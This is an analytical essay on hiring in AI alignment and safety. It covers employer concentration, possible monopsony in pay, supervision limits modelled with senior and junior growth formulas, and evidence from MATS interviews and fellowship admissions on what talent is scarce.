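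In the project's *Coverage roster*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, had 24 of these openings and the Center for AI Safety had 15, together more than half. UK AISI had six and METR three, although they are two of the three largest employers in McAleese's count. The sample covers only organisations whose hiring systems publish a feed, and AIS Hiring Snapshot notes that many senior posts never become public. Still, US cybersecurity postings averaged about 860 a day from January to September 2026, by CyberSN's count.

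In late 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Across the twelve mainly technical employers for which the board gives a number, the concentration index for openings is about 1,300, and the three labs have 54% of the roles. Newcomers can only apply for open roles, so they may face a more concentrated market than existing jobs suggest. The 1,300 is probably too high, because the board gives no number for UK AISI or METR, and the lab figures include lawyers, policy staff and security engineers.

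A fast-growing lab also doesn't necessarily hire many researchers. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles and 28% of OpenAI's in early March 2026. All research, most of it presumably not about safety, made up 12% and 7%. They warn that one listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. This uncertainty matters far more in alignment than in cybersecurity, because a handful of listings at Anthropic could represent a large share of a year's openings.

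Having few openings can make a market look concentrated. If a specialism has three openings in a month, its concentration index for that month can't be below 3,333, even if 50 organisations would hire such a person at some point in the year. This explains some of the high figures that Azar, Marinescu and colleagues found, since small towns advertise few jobs in any one occupation. For someone looking for work that month, the effect is the same whether the cause is few openings or a dominant employer. But the remedies differ, because splitting a dominant employer in two would lower the index without adding any openings.

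In a thin market, one employer's plans can noticeably change the number of openings. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reported fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. A researcher who could work at either company lost some openings and gained others, but one who needed to stay in San Francisco may have gained far fewer.

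### Whether employers hold down pay

Economists worry about concentration mainly because of monopsony, an employer's power to pay less than it would have to if it faced competition for workers. Suppose a lab employs ten researchers at $300,000 each and would have to offer $310,000 to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone the same, it must also give the first ten a raise, so the eleventh costs

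$310,000 + 10 × $10,000 = $410,000

A candidate whose work is worth $400,000 a year to the lab would accept $310,000, but the lab won't make the offer. Monopsony therefore reduces the number of jobs as well as pay, so it could be one reason there are few alignment jobs.

With several employers, the effect depends on the index. In a standard model, each employer chooses how many people to hire while taking the others' hiring as given. On average, the value of one more worker then exceeds pay by this fraction of pay:

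gap = (HHI / 10,000) / ε

ε is the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1% across the market. If ε is 1 (an illustrative figure), the gap is 3% at an index of 324, 7% at 700, and 38% at 3,822, the index for evaluations. There is some evidence that concentration reduces pay in practice. In *Labor Market Concentration* (2022), Azar, Marinescu and Steinbaum compared US markets and found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of concentration was associated with posted wages 5% to 17% lower, depending on the statistical method.

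Lab salaries don't look much like the product of monopsony. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* reports that OpenAI offered base pay of up to $445,000 for a job studying chemical and biological dangers, and describes serious labs as racing to hire people who probe models for weaknesses. Two years earlier, Fortune (2024) reported pay packages of up to $10 million for experienced AI researchers and engineers. High pay alone doesn't rule out monopsony, because a researcher paid $445,000 could be worth $800,000 to the employer. Competition for the same people is better evidence against it, and labs seem to compete a lot.

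Labs compete for these workers with the wider AI industry as well as with other alignment employers. Someone who can do interpretability research can often also train models or build products, so a lab that underpays its safety staff may lose them to an ordinary AI job. The relevant market for pay is therefore closer to the whole of machine learning, and the indices above exaggerate employers' power. These other jobs offer the least protection to people whose skills have few other uses, such as specialists in agent foundations.

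Researchers who think only one or two labs deserve their work limit themselves to a much smaller job market than McAleese's table implies. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment work, left in 2024 for what Fortune describes as basically the same job at Anthropic. Fortune attributes the appeal of such moves to a company's commitment to safety. The move can also be read as competition working as it should, since a worker with a complaint went to a rival. But a lab that knows its researchers would accept few other employers could pay them less, or keep them despite poor conditions. None of the salary reports shows whether any lab does this, and they concern experienced people, who have the most offers.

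Monopsony is also hard to reconcile with a queue of acceptable applicants. The lab in the example would hire an eleventh researcher at $300,000, and stops at ten only because nobody else suitable will work for that. A lab that turns away good candidates who would accept its current pay must have some other reason. It may lack permission to add a position, or an extra junior researcher may require something besides a salary, such as several hours a week of a senior researcher's time.

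## How supervision limits the rate of hiring

If senior researchers' time limits hiring, the limit is slow to lift, because junior researchers take years to become senior. This kind of limit is usually called absorptive capacity, but the term has three meanings.

### Three meanings of absorptive capacity

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term to mean a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, so a company that does its own research can make better use of other people's. In discussions of foreign aid, the term means the amount of aid a country can use well before it runs short of, say, engineers to plan roads or officials to check accounts. Here, it means the number of new alignment staff an organisation can take in and put to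 good use in a given period.

A team can have plenty of absorptive capacity in Cohen and Levinthal's sense and almost none in the hiring sense. Four alignment researchers may understand every important new paper within a week, yet be unable to take on a fifth person because none of them has time to guide a new hire. The hiring sense is closer to how the term is used in aid. A nonprofit with a large grant is much like a ministry with more aid than its engineers can spend well, since both have money but too few people who know the work.

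### Penrose's argument

The economist Edith Penrose gave the classic explanation of this limit in her 1959 book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*. In *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, Tan and Mahoney (2007) summarize her argument that a firm can expand only if managers who know it well plan and carry out the expansion. The firm can't hire such managers from outside, because even very able outsiders have to learn how the firm works. They learn this by working face to face with the existing managers, so training them takes up the time of the same few people who are planning the expansion.

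A firm that grows faster than its managers can handle makes mistakes in the current year and has fewer experienced managers in the next, because its current managers have no time for mentoring. Economists call this the Penrose effect, and it implies that growth tends to slow after a fast burst.

Penrose's limit applies to a firm's rate of growth, not its final size. When an expansion is complete, the newcomers know the firm, the work has partly settled into routines, and the managers have time to expand again. Suppose each experienced manager can train one newcomer a year, and a newcomer is experienced after a year. A firm with ten managers can then have 640 after six years. If it tried to hire the other 630 at once, each of the original ten would have 63 people to train. Similarly, the fact that a lab has only 40 safety researchers today is no evidence that it could never employ 400.

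Tan and Mahoney describe the earlier tests of the Penrose effect as "supportive, but not robust". In two of these tests, American companies that expanded by franchising grew faster than companies that opened their own outlets. Penrose's argument predicts this, since franchisees do much of the managing. But franchisees usually bring their own money too, so a shortage of finance could also explain the result.

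Tan and Mahoney's own study covered Japanese manufacturers that entered the United States between 1978 and 1990. Those that initially sent more staff from Japan were better able to keep growing later, as were those with more experience at home. The proposed reason is that staff from headquarters already knew the company and had time to teach local recruits. Companies may also have sent more people where they already expected to grow. Overall, the evidence makes Penrose's limit plausible, but it comes from franchises and factories, so it can't show how strongly the limit applies to research.

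### A model of seniors and juniors

A simple model shows how supervision could set the pace of hiring. Each senior researcher supervises m juniors. Juniors remain juniors for T years on average, then a fraction p become seniors and the rest leave. Each year, a fraction a of the seniors leave.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Take 100 seniors with two juniors each (m = 2), four years as a junior (T = 4), an even chance of becoming a senior (p = 0.5) and 5% of seniors leaving each year (a = 0.05). Of the 200 juniors, 50 finish each year and 25 of them become seniors. Five seniors leave, so the group gains 20:

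growth = pm/T − a = (0.5 × 2)/4 − 0.05 = 0.20

If the 20 new seniors all start at the end of the year, the group grows by 20% a year. If promotions and departures happen throughout the year and new seniors start supervising at once, growth compounds to e^0.20 − 1, or about 22%.

Vaupel (1981), in *Over-Tenured Universities*, built a similar model for the opposite problem. American universities expected to shrink, and many wanted a smaller share of their staff to have tenure, meaning a permanent post. He held the total number of staff constant, but his equation for yearly changes gives the growth formula above if each senior has m juniors. In his main example, 3% of tenured posts open up each year, junior staff stay for four years, and half of them get tenure. The university ends up with 81% of its staff tenured, or about 0.24 juniors per senior. That is the number at which seniors exactly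 replace themselves:

m = aT/p = (0.03 × 4)/0.5 = 0.24

With the values chosen for alignment, seniors would need 0.4 juniors each to replace themselves. With two juniors each, they train five times as many people as replacement requires, and the surplus expands the field.

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others at their starting values. The yearly figures assume continuous compounding.

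| Change | pm/T − a | Growth per year | Years for seniors to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (m = 2, p = 0.5, T = 4, a = 0.05) | 0.200 | 22% | 3.5 |
| Three juniors per senior (m = 3) | 0.325 | 38% | 2.1 |
| One junior per senior (m = 1) | 0.075 | 8% | 9.2 |
| Three quarters of juniors become seniors (p = 0.75) | 0.325 | 38% | 2.1 |
| One quarter become seniors (p = 0.25) | 0.075 | 8% | 9.2 |
| Three years as a junior (T = 3) | 0.283 | 33% | 2.4 |
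| Six years as a junior (T = 6) | 0.117 | 12% | 5.9 |
| No seniors leave (a = 0) | 0.250 | 28% | 2.8 |
| Twice as many seniors leave (a = 0.10) | 0.150 | 16% | 4.6 |

Departures of seniors matter least here, because doubling them lowers the rate by only five percentage points before compounding. For a single employer, a is the share of seniors who leave and aren't replaced by seniors from outside. In Vaupel's example, 4% of tenured professors leave each year, but outsiders fill a quarter of the vacancies, so a is 3%. An alignment employer can also lower a by recruiting seniors from a rival, though that adds no seniors to the field as a whole.

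Vaupel also splits p into two parts: the share of juniors who stay until their promotion decision, and the share of those who are then promoted. If 83% stay and 60% of them are promoted, p is about 50%. He warns that poor promotion prospects make more juniors leave early, especially in fields such as accounting, where other employers want them. Alignment is probably such a field, since many of its junior researchers could get ordinary AI jobs. An employer could raise p by teaching juniors better or by giving them reasons to stay.

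The formula is somewhat optimistic about growth because it assumes that a quarter of the juniors finish every year. In a growing group, a larger share of the juniors arrived recently, so fewer than a quarter are ready to finish. If every junior takes exactly four years, the growth rate g solves

g + a = pmg / (e^(gT) − 1)

With the same starting values, g is about 0.14, which means growth of 15% a year instead of 22%.

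The 22% figure is close to the growth estimates for technical AI safety, but this is no evidence for the model, because other assumptions would give the same figure. For example, each senior could supervise one junior who is certain to be promoted, or four juniors who each have a one-in-four chance of promotion.

The number of applicants doesn't appear in the formula. In the first year, the group with 100 seniors hires 50 juniors to replace those who finish and another 40 so that the 20 additional seniors can have two each. It hires 90 juniors whether 200 acceptable people apply or 2,000. Additional applicants speed up growth only if they change one of the other numbers:

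- They raise p if employers can use the longer queue to pick people who are more likely to become seniors. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise growth from 22% to 28%.
- They raise m if they need less guidance, so that a senior can take, say, three instead of two.
- They shorten T if they arrive with some of the experience they would otherwise have gained on the job. Someone who has already led research in a closely related field is an extreme case, with T close to zero.

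These numbers also affect one another. An employer can raise m by giving each senior more juniors, but the juniors then get less attention, and fewer may become good enough to supervise others. Going from two juniors per senior to three speeds up growth only if p stays above one third. An employer can also shorten T by promoting people early, but they may then supervise badly.

Even in this model, a surplus of applicants may not last. If 500 acceptable people apply each year and the number of places starts at 90 and grows by 22% a year, there will be a place for all of them after eight or nine years. The number of applicants will then limit hiring. But if the number of acceptable applicants grows as fast as applications to MATS have been growing, the queue will get longer.

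### Why early-stage research may need close supervision

The number of juniors a senior can guide surely depends on the work. A security analyst who checks suspicious emails can follow a written procedure and often finds out the same day whether an alarm was false. A junior alignment researcher who wants to know whether a model conceals its intentions must first decide what would count as concealment. The researcher may then spend months on an experiment that can't answer the question, a flaw that someone more experienced might have noticed in the first week.

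Tan and Mahoney's account of foreign markets helps explain the difference. Routines save managers' time because a firm can pass on a settled procedure more easily than unwritten knowledge. In an uncertain market, managers are still working out what succeeds, so they have less time for newcomers. Newcomers also find it harder to learn from experience, because they can't tell which of their actions led to a good or bad result. This seems to apply at least as much to a new field of research.

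Cohen and Levinthal review research showing that people learn most easily when new material is related to something they already know. In one experiment, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal. Someone who has trained machine learning models should likewise pick up the experimental side of alignment quickly, but may have had little practice in judging which alignment problems are worth working on. Cohen and Levinthal add that people become good at solving a type of problem by practising on many examples, and that brief exposure isn't enough. A researcher who finishes two projects a year has only eight examples to learn from after four years, unless someone senior passes on lessons from many others.

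On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that people who work in shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley or LISA in London learn a great deal that nobody publishes, partly because researchers don't want to state some of their views in public. MATS brings people to these cities, so Kidd has an interest in believing this. He also said that a visitor can get much of the benefit in about three months. If so, access to unpublished knowledge can't be the main reason a junior researcher would need years of supervision.

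Alignment may need less supervision than this account suggests. Some of the work is fairly routine, such as running an established set of tests on a new model or maintaining the software for experiments, and more of it will become routine as methods settle. A young field also has less accumulated knowledge to master than particle physics does. Hobbhahn founded Apollo straight after MATS, which would be very unusual at that stage in an older science. Choosing and interpreting projects may therefore need close supervision, while carrying them out needs much less, and m would depend on how a team divides its work.

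### Evidence from older sciences

If supervision becomes much worse as a group grows, people in large groups should be less productive. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, tested a similar prediction in British biology. They emailed 2,849 group heads and analysed the 398 respondents who had been at the same university for at least five years. The average group had 7.3 members, including its head, 3.0 doctoral students and 2.1 postdocs.

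Groups twice as large published only about 48% more papers. That could mean that heads of large groups neglect their people, but Cook and colleagues found a better explanation. The number of papers P that a group published in five years fitted a straight line, where x is the number of members besides the head:

P = 10.1 + 1.9x

By this equation, a head and three others publish about 16 papers, or 4.0 per person, and a head and twelve others publish about 33, or 2.5 per person. Output per person falls because the head's large contribution is averaged over more people, while each additional member still adds about two papers. A curve that allowed later members to add less didn't fit significantly better.

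This is some evidence, though not strong, that a senior can guide five or six people, at least in an established science. Successful heads probably attract larger groups, which could hide a decline in supervision. Postdocs may also do some of the supervising, in which case the head isn't guiding everyone. The study also counted papers, not what the junior members learned, and a student can contribute to several of a professor's papers without becoming able to run a project alone.

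With five juniors per senior and the other values unchanged, the model would give growth of 78% a year. British biology doesn't grow nearly that fast, because its p is very low. Cook and colleagues cite a Royal Society report in which only 3.5% of Britain's science PhDs gained a permanent academic post. If a doctorate takes four years, a head with three students produces 3 × 0.035 / 4 ≈ 0.026 permanent academics a year, or one every 38 years, which is just about enough to replace the head at retirement. Presumably many more of these students could have become good group heads, but universities didn't have posts for them. In the growth model, p depends on juniors' ability only as long as employers can pay everyone who becomes able to supervise.

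The best evidence on how supervisors affect their students comes from the Nazi government's dismissal of 18% of Germany's mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, mostly because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestors. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the dismissals to separate the effect of good professors from the tendency of good students to seek them out. Papers by the dismissed professors accounted for 47% of the citations in his measure of research quality. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while Hamburg and the University of Munich lost none. Waldinger followed 690 people who completed doctorates between 1923 and 1938, and compared how outcomes changed in departments that lost professors and in those that didn't.

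An increase of one standard deviation in the average quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points. Only 19% of the students became full professors, so 10 points is a rise of about half. In the growth model, this would be a large increase in p that came from the quality of the supervisors rather than their number.

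According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), Waldinger said his results ruled out the possibility that students suffered merely because there were fewer professors, each with more students. This counts against the model's assumption that all supervisors are interchangeable. But it doesn't show that a supervisor can take on more doctoral students without harm. Waldinger's student-faculty ratio included all mathematics students, most of whom became schoolteachers, and the number of doctoral students per supervisor could have changed quite differently.

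Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of local colleagues did not affect professors' productivity, which depended more on good co-authors. Weak colleagues therefore seem to harm beginners much more than established researchers, which fits the idea that beginners learn judgement from the people around them.

The two bodies of work lead to opposite advice. Cook and colleagues recommend paying for more group heads with small groups, unless a junior costs less than a fifth as much as a head. Waldinger recommends large doctoral programs at a few excellent universities. They disagree partly because Cook and colleagues wanted more papers, while Waldinger wanted better careers for students. For an alignment field that is short of supervisors, the effect on students' careers matters more. If Waldinger's result carries over, having a few employers with outstanding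 senior staff could help newcomers in one respect, even though it gives them fewer places to apply. Adding mediocre supervisors would create places for juniors but might lower the share who become good supervisors.

### Management and mentoring

So far "supervision" has covered two kinds of work. Management includes planning projects, keeping them on schedule, reviewing performance and resolving conflicts. Mentoring means helping someone choose a good question, judge whether a result is real, and learn how an experienced researcher thinks. Penrose's argument is mostly about management, and Waldinger's evidence is mostly about mentoring. One person often does both, but a team can run short of either. For example, a nonprofit with a strong operations team may have only one person who can tell whether an interpretability result is meaningful. A lab team may have many strong researchers but nobody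 who wants to manage them.

Research managers mainly relieve the shortage of management. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* calls research management a substantial bottleneck, based largely on a conversation with Kidd. The posts are hard to fill because they require management experience, strong interpersonal skills and some familiarity with safety research, and because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. But a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher. Project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well, so employers can recruit from well outside the field.

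On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called the people he has in mind "amplifiers" and compared them to technical program managers, who coordinate engineering projects and know enough about the technology to follow them. He is an example himself. He has a doctorate in physics but found that research involved less contact with people than he wanted, and he went on to help run MATS.

How much a research manager adds depends on how seniors spend their time. Suppose that each senior can give 12 hours a week to supervision, and that each junior needs three hours of mentoring and three of management. A senior can then take two juniors. If research managers do all the management, the senior can take

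m = 12/3 = 4

and the model's growth rises from 22% to 57% a year. Five seniors would have 20 juniors, who need 60 hours of management a week, or two research managers at 30 hours each. But if a junior needs five hours of mentoring and only one of management, the same change raises m from 2 to just 2.4 and growth from 22% to 28%.

These figures assume a clean division of labour, which is unrealistic. A research manager may notice that a junior has been stuck for three weeks, or persuade a discouraged one to stay, and so improve p as well as m. But a manager who can't judge the research may keep a bad project running smoothly. Research managers also can't easily replace a well-known mentor's reference, which Kidd counts among the main reasons people do well after MATS. As Penrose would have predicted, they need time to learn how the organisation works before they save anyone much effort. They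 can probably learn this faster than they could learn to judge alignment research.

An employer that keeps growing also needs executives who can run a larger organisation. 80,000 Hours reports that the field is short of executives, and that someone who has managed and expanded a team of more than 30 people could be very useful even without much direct experience of AI. A research manager who helps eight people plan their projects may never have done similar work. An organisation could therefore have enough mentors and research managers for its next ten juniors and still be unable to take them on, because nobody there knows how to run an organisation of that size.

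## What employers and program data say is scarce

People who hire for AI safety organisations mostly report that they get plenty of applicants but few who could work without close guidance. This evidence comes from a handful of interview studies and small surveys, and can be partly checked against fellowships' records of their own applicants. Like most figures on hiring, it covers AI safety as a whole rather than alignment alone.

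### Two rounds of interviews

MATS has twice interviewed employers to find out whom its fellowship should train. For the first round, in the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews with researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. They sorted researchers into three types. An Iterator runs many experiments quickly, usually within an established line of research. A Connector links theory to experiments and starts new lines of research. An Amplifier mainly manages people and projects, and is the type Kidd had in mind for research management.

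In 2024, safety teams at frontier labs most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten FTEs also wanted Iterators, but didn't insist on much experience. They rarely wanted another Connector, since most of them existed to pursue one founder's ideas. Organisations developed a strong need for Amplifiers as they approached 20 FTEs. Yet many of the people applying to MATS and similar programs were inexperienced would-be Connectors, so part of the trouble was that applicants were preparing for a role in less demand.

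John Teichman of MATS ran the second round in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations, which included labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks and government bodies. Employers still wanted Iterators, but their main complaint was now about seniority. By their account, a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money for more. This is why, as Zurek noted, employers pick people who need little supervision and turn away promising juniors they would have to train.

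This is the most direct support so far for the premise that supervision limits hiring, and it comes from people in a position to know. But MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, and it includes no count of how many of the 23 named supervision as the obstacle. A long queue of applicants would also make employers selective, since a team with 200 applications for one post will take the most independent person it can find even if it has supervisors to spare. The evidence would be stronger if teams left posts empty when only good juniors applied. Teichman also found that some larger organisations could have absorbed more people but lacked permission to add posts.

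MATS spoke to different people and asked about a wider field the second time, so the two rounds don't measure a trend. Most technical organisations in the second round expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. A reader who asked how well the 2024 report had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked, so its forecasts of demand have no track record yet.

Two smaller studies help show what employers mean by "senior". *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by the training organisation BlueDot, reports that hiring managers at organisations with fewer than 50 staff found it hardest to recruit people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Candidates could show this independence through either years of experience or a few impressive projects. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on answers from 38 leaders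 of AI safety organisations, concludes that people often don't need ten years' experience to contribute. Several of the leaders thought that, outside technical research roles, one to three years of relevant work plus a course or fellowship could be enough. The scarce quality seems to be independence, which usually takes longer to acquire in technical research.

The organisations that BlueDot spoke to also can't match the salaries of big technology companies. Some of the independent people they can't find may be working elsewhere for more money. Under Barnow's definition, a post that stays empty because the employer pays less than the going wage would not count as a shortage.

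### Why employers rely on trusted references

If supervision is scarce, a bad hire wastes a senior researcher's time as well as a salary, so employers want strong evidence about each candidate. In the second round of MATS interviews, employers gave the most weight to having worked with the person or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. They valued this above credentials, job interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, and one complaint was that every professor calls their students brilliant.

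Fellowships help because a mentor can watch someone work for months. Some employers found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. A month may show whether someone works well with a team, but it can hardly show whether they would choose a good second project after the first failed.

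The same preference for insiders' references appears in MATS's admissions. In *Part B* of MATS's unsigned analysis of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, a reference from an AI safety organisation was associated with the largest increase (12.4%) of any reference type in the chance that a mentor would rank the applicant. References from government, policy work or other industries were associated with lower chances.

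These references may do more to get people chosen than to identify who will do well. MATS (2026), the overview of the same analysis, compares applications in earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave. References from AI safety organisations modestly predicted ratings, but other features of the application accounted for most of that relationship. The measured features of applications explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to later ratings. This may be partly an artefact, because few people with low scores got in and received a rating. Still, written applications seem to be a poor guide, and employers seem to have a good reason to prefer people they have seen at work.

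This habit makes the shortage of supervision matter more, because a junior needs a senior's time both to become independent and to get a reference that other employers will believe. Someone who learned alone, or under a professor unknown in the field, may be just as good but still look risky. Employers can therefore recognise only some of the acceptable applicants. MATS proposes that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. This would at least make more use of the time mentors have already spent.

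The ratings don't suggest that the extra applicants have made fellows noticeably better. According to MATS, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, and the share of fellows whom mentors rated highly stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. Kidd reports that applications were growing by half or more each year, so one might have expected the ratings to rise. But mentors may judge each fellow against the others in the cohort, which would keep the average steady even if quality changed. MATS also admitted more people over time, which may have offset the benefit of having more applicants to choose from.

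### How talent can be plentiful and scarce

In February 2026, invitees to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in reducing catastrophic risks, answered a survey, and 59 agreed to publication. The write-up reports broad agreement among attendees that talent, not funding, is the binding constraint on AI safety. This seems to contradict the premise that acceptable applicants outnumber posts.

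The claim is weaker than the number 59 makes it look. The statement about talent summarises memos that attendees wrote for the meeting, not answers to the survey, which asked about the risk of human extinction, the arrival of human-level AI and the best use of resources. The attendees also may not have been thinking of alignment researchers. When respondents could name up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Advocacy and policy were among the top choices. One critic objected that the organisers had picked people who already shared a cluster of views, and guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed this was a fair concern but thought attendees still disagreed widely.

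Even taken at face value, the claim is compatible with a long queue of applicants. Suppose that a nonprofit has money for six equal salaries and that its senior staff have time to guide two juniors. Fifty good juniors apply, and no seniors. The nonprofit hires two people, and a fifty-first junior would change nothing. But if one senior applies who can also guide two juniors, the nonprofit can hire that person and four juniors, or five people in all. One more senior applicant adds three hires, while one more junior adds none. (As Penrose's argument implies, the senior would first need some time to learn how the place works.)

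In this example, talent is the binding constraint, yet the nonprofit turns away 46 good people. Both can be true because "talent" covers juniors as well as the people who could guide them. The earlier hiring formula counted the juniors as applicants and the seniors' time as supervision. One summit respondent drew the same distinction, arguing that recruiting experienced people who can start and lead organisations matters much more than bringing in more juniors.

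The example assumes that the new senior is willing and able to supervise. An excellent researcher who works alone would add one hire, which is still more than another junior would add. But if most of the people employers call senior work alone, hiring them will shorten the queue much less than the example suggests.

### Low acceptance rates and empty places

Zurek's figure of under 3% for many fellowships is close to what programs report. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, says it accepts around 3% of applicants and that such programs usually accept 1% to 5%. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* adds that far more people apply than programs have room for. But these rates don't separate applicants who narrowly missed from those who need more training, so they can't show how large the surplus is.

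The analysis of MATS's summer 2026 applicants comes closest to counting near misses. Mentors ranked 189 of the 2,203 applicants. According to MATS, 126 received offers, and the overview lists about 63 more on a waiting list. There were 17 applicants per offer, but only 1.5 ranked applicants per offer. Mentors had ranked about 3% of the applicants who received no offer.

By this count, there is a modest surplus, much smaller than the rejection rate suggests. The count is probably too low. A language model graded the applications, and about 60% of the applicants who passed the first screen went no further, so mentors never judged them. A mentor with two places also has little reason to rank a tenth candidate. But some of the 63 may have found a place in another program, and someone a mentor would guide for a summer is not necessarily ready for a job.

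Some rejected applicants also become acceptable later. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning MATS applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants did better mostly because they were more likely to pass the early stages. They may have improved, or the weaker ones may not have reapplied.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports unfilled places at many fellowships, which are harder to interpret. Taken literally, they mean that those programs ran out of acceptable applicants, which is the opposite of what the argument needs.

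Another possible explanation is that places often belong to particular mentors, who want different skills. In the MATS analysis, interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while mentors in AI control and oversight valued software engineering and soft skills. One mentor's place can therefore stay empty while another mentor turns good people away, leaving a surplus of candidates overall but a shortage in some specialisms.

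Programs may also fail to recognise good applicants. Zurek points out that a program with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and suspects that it loses many promising people largely by chance. In that case, the ability to judge applicants would be scarce, and more applicants would make the problem worse. Or a program may prefer to leave a place empty rather than give it to a fellow it has doubts about. This would be consistent with scarce supervision, because the program would be protecting its mentors' time.

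Zurek doesn't say how many places stay empty. A program that fills 58 of 60 places is probably being careful, while one that fills 30 has either too few good applicants or a poor way of finding them. Without such figures, the empty places are a good reason to doubt that every fellowship has a large surplus of good applicants, but they aren't a reason to think that most have a shortage.

MATS has had more would-be mentors than places for them for some time, which complicates the claim that mentors are scarce. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when the program expected to take 80. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 115 would-be mentors for a cohort that ended up with 57 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 100 mentors for 120 fellows, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, down from 1.7 a year earlier. A program that was short of mentors would presumably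 have given each of them more fellows. The ratio is rough, since some fellows work with a research group rather than a single mentor.

Employers complain that nobody has time to guide juniors, yet researchers offered to guide nearly three times as many fellows as MATS could take. Some of these researchers may not be good mentors, and guiding a fellow through a ten-week project is a much smaller commitment than hiring one, because the mentor doesn't need a permanent post to offer and the project ends in August even if it goes badly. But at least some of them must have had time to guide a junior and no post to offer. For them, the obstacle to hiring is money or permission, so a lack of supervision only partly explains why more juniors aren't hired.

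### Many applicants for generalist posts, few suitable

By most accounts, generalists (people who run programs, operations, recruitment or whole organisations) are harder to find than junior researchers. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours named good chiefs of staff among the hardest people to recruit, along with people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Zurek reports that heads of operations are particularly scarce, citing five interviews with senior operations staff and other data, all unpublished.

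Many of these posts attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. The organisers of one training program for generalists roughly estimate, from their own hiring and anecdotes, that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often get between none and five. They were recruiting for their program at the time, so they had a reason to stress the contrast. If they are even roughly right, the surplus of qualified applicants is limited to research and doesn't extend to the work that supports it.

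Like the shortage of executives, this can hold back the hiring of researchers. Zurek suggests that a good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers. This adds a fourth input to the earlier formula, alongside applicants, supervision and money.

Job advertisements show that employers see leading and researching as different jobs. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses three years of AI safety and security listings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Of 349 leadership posts, 52% called for management skills and 36% for operations, but only 9% for research. Zurek concludes that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong way to fill these posts. Her data don't show whether employers lack research supervisors. Only 148 of the 1,571 listings that asked for research skills also asked for management skills, but the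 job board tags only the most important skills, and she expects that employers fill many senior posts without advertising.

Employers may be making generalists scarcer than necessary. They often want someone with years of professional experience who also knows AI safety well and shares its aims, but Zurek writes that most candidates are either well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors. Organisations can usually hire from outside the field for finance and legal work. For program management and field-building they look for insiders, and Zurek sees almost no outside source of people with field-building experience. When a reader questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but are very difficult to find. Another reader still found the claim astounding and pointed to the environmental, labour and social justice movements, which have done field-building for decades. If the problem is finding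 these people, employers could work on it without waiting for a new training program.

Zurek reports that technical posts typically pay better than generalist ones, and that founders and leaders of organisations often earn little more than they would as researchers. This raises a further doubt, because employers normally offer more for scarce workers they badly need. Nonprofits may be slow to change their pay scales, donors may dislike large salaries for administrators, or employers may value generalists less than they claim in interviews. Better pay might also persuade some of the students who run university AI safety groups to stay in that kind of work, though most aim to become researchers.

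### Data that would decide the matter

The studies agree, but they are only partly independent of each other. Zurek's review relies on Teichman's and BlueDot's interviews for its account of technical hiring, so it adds little new evidence on that point. Kidd helped with both rounds of MATS interviews and was the main source for 80,000 Hours' case that research managers are scarce. The field is also small. McAleese counted 116 organisations, technical and non-technical, and more than 150 people took part in the studies above, so some leaders have probably given the same opinion several times.

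Each of the organisations that questioned employers also runs a programme that its conclusions favour. MATS, which runs a fellowship, found that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. BlueDot recommended its own free course as the way to get started. This doesn't make them wrong. Employers also have reasons to answer as they do, since it is more comfortable for a manager to blame a lack of independent candidates than to admit that the salary is too low or that the team trains people badly.

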